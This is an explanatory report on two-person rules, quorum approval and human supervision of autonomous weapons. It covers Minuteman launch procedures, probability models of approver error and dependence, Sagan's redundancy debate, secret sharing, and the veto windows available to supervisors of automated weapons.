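# Two-Person Rules, Quorum Approval and Human Supervision of Autonomous Weapons

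## What two-person rules, quorums and human supervision of weapons are

In the launch control center of an American Minuteman III nuclear missile, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment to cast a launch vote, and the missile needs votes from two separate crews to launch. An automatic air-defence system on a warship finds incoming missiles and fires at them by itself, and a human operator supervises it to stop it if it is about to hit something else. The nuclear missile therefore can't launch unless people act, while the air-defence system fires unless its operator stops it.

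Armed forces use two-person rules, quorums and human supervision to guard against mistakes and misuse. The main difference is that two-person rules and quorums block an action until enough people approve it, whereas a supervised weapon can attack unless someone stops it. Much of the argument over autonomous weapons is about whether a person who can stop an attack protects as well as a person who must approve it.

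### Joint approval and the two ways it can fail

A two-person rule requires two authorized people to take part in an act, so that neither can do it alone. Official documents also call this two-person integrity, two-person control or the two-person concept. Banks apply such rules to vaults, and armed forces apply them to cryptographic keys and nuclear weapons.

Quorum approval requires at least k of n authorized people to consent to an act. The two-person rule is the case k = 2. If n is also 2, either person can veto the act, but if n is 5, blocking it takes four refusals (in general, n − k + 1).

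The Minuteman procedure combines a veto with a quorum. Either officer in a crew can block that crew's vote by not turning a key. Votes from any two crews are enough to launch. Wiese reports in *The myth of the big red button*, an article from the Air Force's own public affairs staff, that this has two purposes: to stop a single crew that has "gone rogue" from launching, and to let several crews together override one that tries to block a launch the president has ordered.

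Those purposes address two kinds of error: wrongful approval, in which an act goes ahead when it should not, and wrongful refusal, in which somebody blocks or delays an act that should go ahead. Missile officers use "nuclear surety" to mean being able to prevent a launch the president has not ordered, and "positive control" to mean being able to carry out a launch when the order comes. The Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for the US Congress, describes the same two aims for the whole nuclear command network. The aims conflict because an extra required signature that stops a bad act can also delay a good one. Anyone who claims that a control makes a weapon "safer" therefore also needs to explain how it affects the acts that should go ahead.

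### What the second person is there to do

A second person may be there to prevent unauthorized acts, catch mistakes in procedure, or judge whether an authorized act is right. A rule that serves one of these purposes might not serve another.

Preventing unauthorized acts, such as theft, sabotage or a launch that nobody ordered, requires little judgment from the second person. The act has to be physically impossible without them, and they have to be unlikely to join a plot. The layout of the controls can help prevent one person from acting alone. At the control center that the National Park Service preserves as a historic site, the launch switches were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to turn both keys.

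To catch mistakes in procedure, such as a skipped step or a wrong connection, a colleague must know how the task should go as well as be in the room. The U.S. Air Force (2020) nuclear safety instruction addresses both mistakes and unauthorized acts, since its two-person concept covers any "incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" by a lone individual. Each team member must hold a certificate of personal reliability as a safeguard against sabotage. To help catch errors, members must also know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly.

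Judging whether an act is right is different from checking that it was authorized. The second person must determine whether the target is what the order assumes, whether the attack is lawful, and whether the person who gave the order misread the situation. That requires information from outside the procedure, enough time to weigh it, and permission to refuse. Missile crews can check that an order is genuine but have no authority to review the decision behind it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on nuclear command explains that the president alone can authorize nuclear use. Military advisers may give counsel if the president seeks it, and must then transmit and implement the order.

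Personnel screening follows the same logic. According to Wiese, the Air Force's reliability program screens out both people who might launch without an order and those who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. In this system, a crew member who hesitates over a genuine order counts as a source of wrongful refusal. In the 1970s the Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering, who was training for missile duty, after he asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president, a question the procedure did not address.

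A two-person rule can be excellent at stopping a rogue officer but useless against a bad order, because two officers who turn their keys on a genuine but mistaken command have complied with the rule. The rule is a safeguard against unauthorized launch, which limits what can be learned from it about other weapons. With an air-defence battery or an attack drone, much of the danger is that an authorized operator, following the correct procedure, attacks the wrong thing. A second person's approval reduces that danger only if that person can assess the target.

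### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to striking it the kill chain. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, condenses it to identifying, tracking and engaging a target. An engagement is a single use of a weapon against a target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as DoD Directive 3000.09, has a finer list of functions that a machine may perform. Together with the decision to use the weapon at all, they give roughly these steps:

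1. Activation: a commander decides to use the weapon in a certain area and for a certain purpose, and an operator switches it on or launches it.
2. Detection and tracking: sensors pick up an object and follow it.
3. Identification: a person or a program classifies the object, say as a hostile missile or a civilian aircraft.
4. Selection: a person or a program settles on this object, or this group of objects, as the one to attack.
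5. Firing: a person or a program chooses the moment and releases the munition.
6. Guidance: the munition steers itself, or an operator steers it, to the target.

The order of target selection and launch varies. A fighter pilot picks a target and then launches a missile at it. A loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to strike, is launched before it has a target.

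People can have three roles in this sequence. A human is *in the loop* if the weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen or approved. A human is *on the loop* if the system attacks unless a supervising person stops it. In the third arrangement, a person activates the weapon, which then attacks without any further human decision. Many writers call this "out of the loop", which is slightly overstated because someone still chose which weapon to send, where and when. US policy gives weight to that earlier choice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons, the human judgment that the Pentagon requires can lie in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and need not involve manual control.

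### Three classes of weapon

The Pentagon classifies weapons mainly by who selects the targets. The Congressional Research Service matches those classes to the three places just described, though borderline cases do not fit exactly.

| Step | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous, with a supervisor | Autonomous, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating the weapon | Person | Person | Person |
| Detecting, tracking, identifying | Person or machine | Machine | Machine |
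| Selecting the target | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Firing and guidance | Person or machine | Machine | Machine |
| Halting an attack under way | Depends on the weapon | Person can intervene | Machine, within limits that people set beforehand |

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The standard example is a "fire and forget" missile, which homes in without further help once the operator has chosen the target and launched it. Software may find and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot, as long as the operator chooses which to engage. Having a person in the loop does not guarantee that an attack can be stopped. The operator may be unable to recall a fire-and-forget missile after launch, whereas the supervisor of a more autonomous system can still intervene.

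It is less clear how tightly an operator must define a group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies under the directive, but a model of tank does not. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter to seek cover before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for individual tanks that may have belonged to the formation, it is doubtful that a person selected them in any useful sense, because the human decision was about a formation that no longer exists.

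An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets on its own while an operator monitors it and can halt its engagements. The typical case is the automatic defence of a crewed ship or a base, for which the Department of Defense makes special provision when attacks are too fast or too numerous for an operator to approve every shot. The design is driven by the fear of wrongful refusal, since waiting for approval of each shot against a salvo of missiles would let some of them through. An engagement therefore goes ahead unless the operator stops it. The operator can prevent a wrongful approval only between the first chance to notice an intended engagement and the last moment to stop it, an interval called the veto window in this report. The US definition requires an operator who can end engagements before damage becomes unacceptable, but not necessarily one who can prevent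 the first shot.

In US usage, an autonomous weapon system is any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes systems that a human supervises. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that operates without a supervisor, has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. Its operators decide where to send it, and the drone finds the radar. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Russia deployed a newer example, the V2U loitering munition, in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly choose and strike targets with no radio link to an operator.

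A weapon's hardware does not always reveal its class. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, yet in a 2023 interview its chief executive described an operator who must make the final call on each target. That is a human in the loop, with the drone's capacity for greater autonomy left unused. STM, the Turkish manufacturer of the Kargu-2 drone, states that a human operator fully performs its strike missions. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's possible use in Libya without a data link between operator and munition, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which STM disputes. A change of orders or settings can move the same drone between classes, so the degree of human control depends on how a unit uses the weapon as well as how it was built.

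Software used upstream of a weapon also complicates human supervision. Suppose a program combines sensor feeds and ranks targets, and an officer approves one for an ordinary guided bomb. The officer is in the loop, but the program has shaped nearly everything the officer sees. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argues for treating such an AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system. Whatever its merits as a legal definition, this seems right at least as a guide to where errors will enter.

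The categories are also under official revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon in June to update the 2023 directive within 90 days, so the directive's wording may have changed since. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from the same month, the US military had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. The new doctrine describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which can also be true because the official was describing the present.

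### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on how well these arrangements protect comes from several kinds of sources, each with its own limits. A mathematical model can show how much a second approver would help if two people erred independently, but not whether real officers do. Written rules show what an armed force demands, but practice can differ from a label, as it did with the Altius, which was used more cautiously than its label implied. Experiments can isolate a cause, for instance by giving some participants faulty advice from a machine and others no advice, but everyone taking part knows that nobody will die. Accident investigations reconstruct what approvers and supervisors saw and did in real cases, but because they start from failures, they don't show how often the same arrangement worked. Reports from wars come closest to the conditions that matter, but they are the hardest to check because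 armed forces keep many of the records secret and manufacturers have products to sell.

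## Theory: how much protection a second approver or a quorum adds

If one officer wrongly approves one bad request in 100, a rule that requires two such officers lets through one in 10,000, as long as their errors are unrelated. In practice, two officers often share the same data, training and commander, and a second approval then adds much less protection.

### Approvers who err independently

Suppose each approver has probability a of approving a bad request and probability r of refusing a good one. The two numbers are separate because they apply to different requests. A very cautious approver has a low a and a high r.

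Under a k-of-n rule, a bad request goes ahead if at least k of the n people approve it. For any particular group of j people, the chance that all of them approve and everyone else refuses is a^j × (1 − a)^(n − j), since the probabilities of independent events multiply. There are C(n, j) such groups, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. Adding up the cases in which j is k or more gives:

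P(wrongful approval) = sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × a^j × (1 − a)^(n − j)

Since n − k + 1 refusals block a good request, the same reasoning gives:

P(wrongful refusal) = sum, for j from n − k + 1 to n, of C(n, j) × r^j × (1 − r)^(n − j)

Suppose, for illustration, that each approver has a 1% chance of approving a bad request (a) and a 5% chance of refusing a good one (r). With a strict pair, a bad request goes ahead only if both people err, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. A good request gets both approvals with probability 0.95 × 0.95, so it fails 9.75% of the time. With a 2-of-3 rule, the chance of wrongful approval is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, about 0.03%, and the chance of wrongful refusal is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, about 0.7%.

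| Rule | Bad requests that go ahead | Good requests that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 14.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.12% |

Compared with a single approver, the strict pair cuts wrongful approvals by a factor of 100 but nearly doubles wrongful refusals, since either member can block. Adding a third person while still requiring two approvals triples the pair's wrongful approvals, because three different pairs of people might err together. It also cuts the pair's wrongful refusals by a factor of 13, because one person's mistaken refusal no longer blocks approval. The 2-of-3 quorum therefore makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single approver, and a 3-of-5 quorum makes fewer of both than the pair.

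Raising k, the number of approvals required, protects against wrongful approval, and raising n, the number of possible approvers, protects against wrongful refusal, so an armed force with enough people can guard against both. The formula does not account for the extra time it takes to reach and brief five approvers rather than two, or for the need for each approver to know enough to judge the request.

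### Errors that go together

When two approvers' errors are not independent, the chance that both err is the chance that the first errs multiplied by the chance that the second errs *given that the first has*. The second probability is hard to estimate. The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which grew out of work at Sandia National Laboratories in the early 1950s on how human error affects the reliability of nuclear weapons. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*.

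The handbook divides dependence into five levels. If p is the chance that the second person errs when judging alone, the chance of an error after the first person's error is:

- zero dependence: p
- low dependence: (1 + 19p) / 20
- moderate dependence: (1 + 6p) / 7
- high dependence: (1 + p) / 2
- complete dependence: 1

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that the five THERP equations are cases of a single formula, d + (1 − d) × p, where the degree of dependence d is 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. The formula can describe a second approver who repeats the first one's error a fraction d of the time and otherwise judges afresh, with error probability p.

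With p = 1% and low dependence, the second person's chance of error if the first person has erred is (1 + 0.19) / 20, or 5.95%. Multiplying this by the first person's 1% gives a joint error of about 0.06%. The table repeats the calculation for each level of dependence. It also shows how often the pair wrongly refuses a good request, assuming the same levels of dependence between their correct approvals.

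| Dependence | Second errs, given that the first did | Pair approves a bad request | Pair refuses a good request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1% | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Low | 6% | 0.06% | 9.5% |
| Moderate | 15% | 0.15% | 9.1% |
| High | 50.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% |
| Complete | 100% | 1% | 5% |

Even low dependence between two approvers makes wrongful approval six times as likely as it would be if they were independent. At complete dependence, the pair performs exactly like one person. Wrongful refusals become less common as dependence rises, because two people who think alike rarely block each other. An organization that judges its approvers by how few requests they block could therefore mistake growing dependence for an improvement.

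Dependence also means that, past a certain point, money is better spent making approvers less alike than making each one more accurate. If the approvers are independent, halving each one's error rate cuts the joint error rate to a quarter. At high dependence, it only halves the joint rate, from 0.5% to 0.25%. Moving the original pair from high to low dependence would cut the 0.5% rate by a factor of more than eight.

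The evidence for the percentages is weak. Swain and Guttmann recommended using measured values wherever these existed, and chose their own to give believable answers. They had tried about 25%, 50% and 75% for the middle levels, but dropped them because the jump from zero to low dependence was too large. According to Yang and Park, engineers have nevertheless applied the equations unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park's first estimates, from students starting up a simulated reactor, range from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate is based on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and the actions were successive steps by the same operator. The estimates are therefore weak evidence about two approvers, except that they show dependence can vary widely between tasks.

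In their handbook, Swain and Guttmann call it "most unusual" for a doer and a checker to be fully independent. They consider complete dependence between two people unusual too, but less so. They advise assuming high dependence when one person works while the other reads out the instructions and checks, which means the checker misses about half the errors. The second person then roughly halves wrongful approvals instead of cutting them a hundredfold. These assumptions can be tested with experiments on second checkers.

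### Where dependence comes from

Shared data is the hardest source of dependence to remove, because careful checking doesn't help. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a taxpayer who hands an accountant a wrong but believable record of expenses. The accountant cannot catch the error, because all of the accountant's work relies on that record. But if the taxpayer also prepares a return separately, the two people's arithmetic mistakes may be independent. Since the same pair can be completely dependent for one kind of error and independent for another, a single figure can't describe their dependence.

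In another of their examples, a technician calibrates three safety settings with the same test equipment. If the technician got each setting wrong 1% of the time, independently, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But they also put the chance of setting up the equipment wrongly at 1%, and that mistake would make every setting wrong unless the technician noticed something odd. They guess that needing to adjust a second setting would arouse suspicion 90% of the time. All three would then be wrong one time in 1,000, a thousand times as often as if the errors were independent.

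If software labels an airliner as a hostile aircraft, two officers looking at the same radar track on the same display both see the wrong label. Suppose that half of each approver's 1% error comes from pictures so misleading that anyone would approve, and the other half from personal lapses. Two officers who must both approve then wrongly approve about 0.5% of bad requests, and so does a 3-of-5 quorum. Adding approvers cannot push the rate below 0.5% unless someone gets a different picture, for instance from another sensor.

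Similarly, people trained in the same rule of thumb will misapply it in the same cases, and an ambiguous instruction tends to mislead everyone who reads it with the same expectations. The nuclear regulator's newer method, set out in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), has the analyst look for such causes directly. The analyst asks how a first failure changes the conditions for the next action, and looks for links through shared systems, location, personnel, timing and procedures.

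Swain and Guttmann expect dependence to grow when people resemble each other in status, training and responsibility. A large difference in rank can also reduce protection, if a junior approver hesitates to contradict a superior who has already agreed. Having the junior person answer first, without knowing the superior's view, would remove that pressure.

The last source is reliance on the other person. Swain and Guttmann describe a factory where this left effectively no check, even though the assembler and the inspector each had instructions. The inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for a bolt, watch the assembler apply it, and read the meter. Swain and Guttmann would normally have credited such a check with catching 90% of errors. Instead, the assembler called over a friend, who asked what the torque was supposed to be. The assembler told him, then watched him instead of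 the meter until the friend said it was fine.

Two checkers can also rely on each other. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, cites two pilots who were supposed to confirm the identity of some helicopters independently. The second pilot could not see them clearly and reported only that there were two, and each pilot assumed that the other had identified them. Dependence can occasionally be negative, as when a checker takes extra care over a novice's work. Swain and Guttmann leave that case out of their equations because they consider it rare in power plants.

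### Sagan's argument that redundancy can reduce safety

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that extra people can do harm, rather than just add little protection. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to post more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that this could backfire through common-mode errors, shirking and overcompensation.

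A common-mode error is a fault that disables every component at once. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) illustrates this with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A second engine helps if the first one stops, but each added engine could also catch fire and bring down the plane. Similarly, each added guard could be an insider who helps the attackers. If one guard in 1,000 would do so, a force of ten has about a 1% chance of including at least one such guard, and a force of 50 has nearly a 5% chance.

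This argument is weaker for approvers than for guards, because one corrupt approver under a two-person rule cannot authorize anything alone, while one corrupt guard may be able to open a gate. The danger returns if the job gives approvers access or information they can abuse alone, such as knowledge of where the weapons are.

Approvers can shirk, which means they try less hard because they believe somebody else will do the work. By the equations, two independent approvers still stop more bad requests than one careful person with a 1% error rate until their own error rates reach 10%, since 10% of 10% is 1%. With high dependence, they lose this advantage once each errs about 2% of the time. A mild loss of care can therefore cancel the benefit of a second approver, but only when dependence is already high.

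Overcompensation is the tendency to take greater risks because a safeguard seems to make them acceptable. A commander might send a doubtful target forward, assuming that the second approver will stop it if it is wrong. A highly dependent pair of approvers halves wrongful approvals, so merely doubling the number of bad requests would cancel the gain. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, adds that people find ways around safeguards that burden them.

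Several replies to Sagan concern the size of these effects. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) pointed out that the result depends heavily on how one models shirking. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is worthless. Bunn instead had each new guard lower the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The force then performs far better than Sagan's ever does, and it eventually declines but never collapses. With a 5% reduction, the force quickly approaches full effectiveness and stays there. No public data showed which curve was right, and Bunn suggested collecting some from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already stage.

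He also noted that more people can make insiders less dangerous. A larger force can assign two people to every critical task, which a small force may not have enough members to do. Russia's nuclear weapon guards use a three-person rule. Ghaffarzadegan recounts that other critics questioned the comparison with engineering. George Apostolakis doubted that additional guards count as redundancy, because a single guard may not be able to do the whole job, and Yellman thought Sagan had overstated the pitfalls.

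Swain and Guttmann had already addressed shirking in the handbook. They call it a misconception that people who know their work will be checked become so careless that the plant would do better without a checker. They knew of no case in their field where that had happened. But they were comparing having no checker with having one who does check, and the inspector in the torque story did not check.

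Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's mechanisms in a computer simulation in which administrators keep hiring guards until a site seems secure enough. When the simulation included infiltrators and a fixed capacity for supervising guards, security rose at first and then fell before reaching its target. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration worse. Overcompensation left the site more exposed to a common-mode error but did not reduce security by itself. The simulation shows that Sagan's account is consistent and that its parts interact, but not how large the effects are at a real site, because Ghaffarzadegan had to assume their strengths.

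Sagan's warning is sound, but the exchange does not establish it as a general result. For weapons approval, shirking and overcompensation seem to be his more serious concerns, because both involve the dependence between approvers that already limits the value of adding a second one.

### The always/never dilemma

Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies civilian control of the armed forces, gave the conflict between wrongful approval and wrongful refusal its best-known name, the "always/never dilemma". In his account of nuclear command, leaders want weapons that *always* work when the proper authority orders their use and *never* go off otherwise. Missile officers call these aims positive control and nuclear surety. Locks and additional approvals help prevent accidental or unauthorized use, while giving authority to commanders in the field helps ensure that the weapons can be used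 even if an attack has killed their superiors.

*Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage from Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* about what American leaders wanted from nuclear forces. They wanted the forces to be effective even after a catastrophic attack, but also wanted no serious accidents, accidental detonations or unauthorized use. Sagan concluded that the armed forces had done worse at this during the Cold War than the public knew, but better than anyone should have expected.

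In the quorum formula, the dilemma is a choice of k and n. With independent approvers and the error rates used above, moving from a strict pair to a 2-of-3 quorum lets through about two more of every 10,000 bad requests, while about 900 fewer of every 10,000 good requests fail. If good and bad requests are equally common, the pair is better only when a wrongful approval does more than about 450 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

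That condition may well hold for nuclear weapons in peacetime, when a delay does little harm and an unauthorized detonation would be a catastrophe. It is much less likely to hold for a ship under missile attack, where the crew could die if the ship fails to fire. The break-even ratio also depends on how often requests are bad. If only one request in 100 is bad, the ratio rises to about 45,000, because nearly all the requests whose outcome the rule changes are good ones.

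War also changes the rates. An approver who is dead, asleep or out of radio contact has the same effect on a good request as one who refuses it. If each person fails to approve a good request 30% of the time instead of 5%, a strict pair blocks 51% of good requests, a 2-of-3 quorum 22% and a 3-of-5 quorum 16%. A rule that looks tolerable in an exercise can therefore fail in war. Planners may be tempted to name more substitutes or relax the rule in a crisis, which weakens the "never" requirement when the danger of a mistake is high.

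### Collusion and coercion

Error rates are little help in estimating how well the rule works against people who are trying to defeat it, because mistakes happen more or less at random, while a conspirator looks for a willing partner and waits for a good moment. Bunn observes that security is harder to design than safety because an intelligent attacker may think of something the designers did not.

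For such cases, a better measure is how many dishonest members a quorum can withstand. Suppose t of the n members are dishonest and an act needs k approvals. The dishonest members cannot authorize an act on their own if k is at least t + 1. They cannot block an act that everyone else supports if k is at most n − t, the number of honest members. These conditions can both hold only if n is at least 2t + 1. A 2-of-3 quorum therefore withstands one dishonest member, whether that person wants to launch or prevent a launch, and a 3-of-5 quorum withstands two. A strict pair prevents one member from launching alone but allows either member to block a launch.

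Spare members create more opportunities for collusion. With a strict pair, only those two people can conspire, whereas in a 2-of-10 quorum any of 45 pairs could. The risk is greater if the members know each other well, because they can then find out who might be willing.

Screening reduces the risk but can create false confidence. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, organizations that see their staff as a carefully chosen elite may assume that insider threats exist only elsewhere. Its example is the failure to remove Sikh bodyguards from Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's security unit after her violent crackdown on Sikh separatists in 1984. Two of those bodyguards killed her that October, and a rule requiring any two guards to act together would not have stopped them.

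Coercion can work even when every approver is loyal. An attacker who can threaten two officers in the same room may get both approvals as easily as one, and a superior with power over both careers can pressure them less openly. Distance between the approvers helps against the attacker, as does a signal that lets an officer secretly report a threat. At least one approver should report to someone else to guard against pressure from the superior.

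Measures against collusion and coercion can conflict with those against honest error. Long-standing partners may be good at noticing each other's mistakes, but they are also better placed to collude. Keeping approvers apart makes collusion and coercion harder, but the approvers then can't compare what they have seen.

### Enforcing a quorum with mathematics

All of this assumes that nobody can ignore the rule. Physical locks can enforce a two-person rule, and split codes on nuclear weapons do so by giving each person only part of the code. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published secret sharing, a method that does the same for any quorum. It divides a secret, such as an unlocking code, into n shares so that any k of them recover it and any k − 1 reveal nothing.

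The method for k = 2 rests on the fact that two points determine a straight line while one point does not. Let the secret be 7. The person who sets up the system picks a random slope, say 3, and forms the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. All arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning that one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11. The three shares are points on this line:

- f(1) = 10, which gives the share (1, 10)
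- f(2) = 13, which leaves a remainder of 2 and gives (2, 2)
- f(3) = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5 and gives (3, 5)

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0, which none of the three people holds. If the first two combine their shares, they can see that the value changes from 10 to 2 between x = 1 and x = 2. That change is −8, which equals 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from the first share gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The second and third people find the same slope from 5 − 2 = 3, and going back two steps from (2, 2) gives 2 − 6 = −4, which equals 7 modulo 11.

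From the first person to the third, the value changes by 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps. Each step is again 3, so the secret is again 7.

A person with only the share (1, 10) learns nothing about the secret. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 10, and if it were 1, the slope would have to be 9. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits the share with exactly one slope, and because the slope was chosen at random, each secret remains as likely as before. Cutting a code in half is weaker, because someone with one half has only the remaining digits to guess. A larger quorum of k people uses a polynomial curve of degree k − 1, which k points determine, instead of a line. Real systems replace 11 with a very large prime to make guessing impractical.

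The guarantee holds against everyone without enough shares, including the holders' commanders, but the basic scheme doesn't stop anyone who sees the recovered code from keeping it and using it again without a quorum. A dishonest holder can also corrupt the result by giving a false share. If the second person hands over (2, 4) instead of (2, 2), the first two shares give a secret of 5, and no one can tell from the calculation who lied. Later schemes let holders approve a specific message without ever assembling the secret, and make false shares detectable.

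In every version, a correct recovery proves only that someone used k valid shares. Fewer than k people may have taken part, since one person may have stolen or borrowed another's share, and those who did take part may not have acted freely or judged well. Two officers who enter their shares without looking at the target recover the same 7 as two who spent an hour checking it.

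## Theory: approving an attack compared with being able to stop one

Under a quorum rule, an approver who is asleep, busy or out of radio contact counts as a refusal, whereas a supervised weapon can go ahead with its attack if its supervisor is unavailable for the same reasons.

### When nobody answers

Let q be the chance that a person reviews an intended attack properly and gets an answer to the weapon in time. As before, a is the chance that someone who reviews a bad attack lets it through, and r is the chance that they block a good one. With a human in the loop:

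P(bad attack goes ahead) = q × a

P(good attack fails) = (1 − q) + q × r

With a human on the loop, the term for missing answers moves to the other line:

P(bad attack goes ahead) = (1 − q) + q × a

P(good attack fails) = q × r

The table uses the earlier error rates of 1% for a and 5% for r.

| Attacks reviewed in time (q) | Bad attacks that go ahead: in the loop | Bad attacks that go ahead: on the loop | Good attacks that fail: in the loop | Good attacks that fail: on the loop |
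|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 10.9% | 14.5% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 2.5% |

A person who always answers in time does equally well whether the job is to approve attacks or to stop them. The two arrangements differ only when nobody reviews an attack, which then does not happen under an approval rule but goes ahead under supervision.

The difference grows when a weapon malfunctions. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls approval of each attack a natural fail-safe, because the weapon stops after every task and waits for approval. A supervised weapon repeats its mistake until the supervisor understands the problem and intervenes. If it fires every 10 seconds and the supervisor needs a minute to intervene, it makes about six wrongful attacks. In Scharre's worst case, an autonomous weapon and others with the same fault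 fire until their magazines are empty.

An approver who is unsure can withhold approval, but a supervisor who is unsure has to interrupt an attack already under way. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, objects that this undermines the presumptions in the laws of war that protect civilians, such as the rule that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Ordering supervisors to stop every doubtful attack would answer part of the objection, provided they had time to notice their doubts.

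Approval loses its advantage if approvers say yes to every attack they have no time to review. The share of bad attacks that go ahead then rises to (1 − q) + q × a, the same as under supervision. Sharkey therefore also rejects having a program pick one target and a person approve it. How often people approve attacks without reviewing them is a question for experiments.

Designers can set one default for when the supervisor is silent and another for when the communications link fails. A weapon might attack unless stopped while the link works, but hold fire when the link fails. The original 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, which the DoD has since replaced, had a rule of this kind for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, which were not to select and attack new targets by themselves if communications failed. If a weapon holds fire when the link fails, an enemy can block its attacks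 by jamming. CSIS describes most of today's remotely operated systems as scrap once they lose their link. If the weapon instead attacks by default when the link fails, jamming prevents the supervisor from stopping it.

### The veto window as a time budget

To stop an attack, a supervisor must notice it, understand it, decide and transmit the order, and the weapon must then have time to obey. The veto works only if:

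notice + understand + decide + transmit + stop ≤ veto window

Suppose an attack can be stopped only within 30 seconds. The supervisor takes 5 seconds to notice the engagement, 20 to understand it and decide what to do, and 2 to transmit the order, which leaves 3 for the weapon to stop. If the weapon needs 4, the veto fails even though the supervisor made no mistake. A fire-and-forget missile may leave no time to intervene after launch. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, points out that legal practice often tolerates this lack of time.

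Now suppose three engagements begin at once and the supervisor assesses them one at a time. Even if the supervisor notices all three within 5 seconds, the first assessment ends at 25 seconds, the second at 45 and the third at 65, so only the first is finished in time. The supervisor could halt the other two without assessing them, but if their targets are real missiles, that leaves the ship undefended against them.

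The length of the window depends largely on speed and distance. A missile that radar first detects 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, arrives in 50 seconds. If an interceptor must launch 20 seconds before impact, the supervisor has up to 30 seconds. A missile flying twice as fast arrives in 25 seconds, which leaves only 5. The window is shorter still if the system fires as soon as it can.

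Designers can give supervisors more time by displaying objects before the weapon selects them as targets. A supervisor who has already checked an aircraft's route and radio contact may need only a few seconds to decide whether to stop an attack on it.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) raises the question of whether a person controls a weapon if they have very little time to veto its choice. By the time budget, they do only if they can complete every step of a veto in the time available, even if the console has a veto button. The paper also calls for guidelines on when a supervisor should override the weapon. Such guidelines could shorten the decision, since a supervisor who has to work out the criteria during an engagement will probably run out of time.

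In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), ARI, an advocacy group, recommends that the US Congress require a decision window of at least 5 seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it would not cover time-critical defences. ARI draws partly on laboratory research into how quickly drivers of automated cars grasp a situation, and puts the minimum for even basic awareness at about 3 seconds, with worthwhile gains up to about 7.

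In the example above, a 5-second window closes just as the supervisor notices the engagement. A window that short would help someone who was already watching the target and saw an obvious error, but not someone who had to investigate. ARI calls 5 seconds a minimum and says that operators also need training and a good display. But ARI also says in the same paper that an operator cannot process and override a recommendation in 10 seconds or less, which is hard to reconcile with a 5-second minimum. Even with a delay, a weapon that fires when the 5 seconds are up will attack unless the supervisor stops it.

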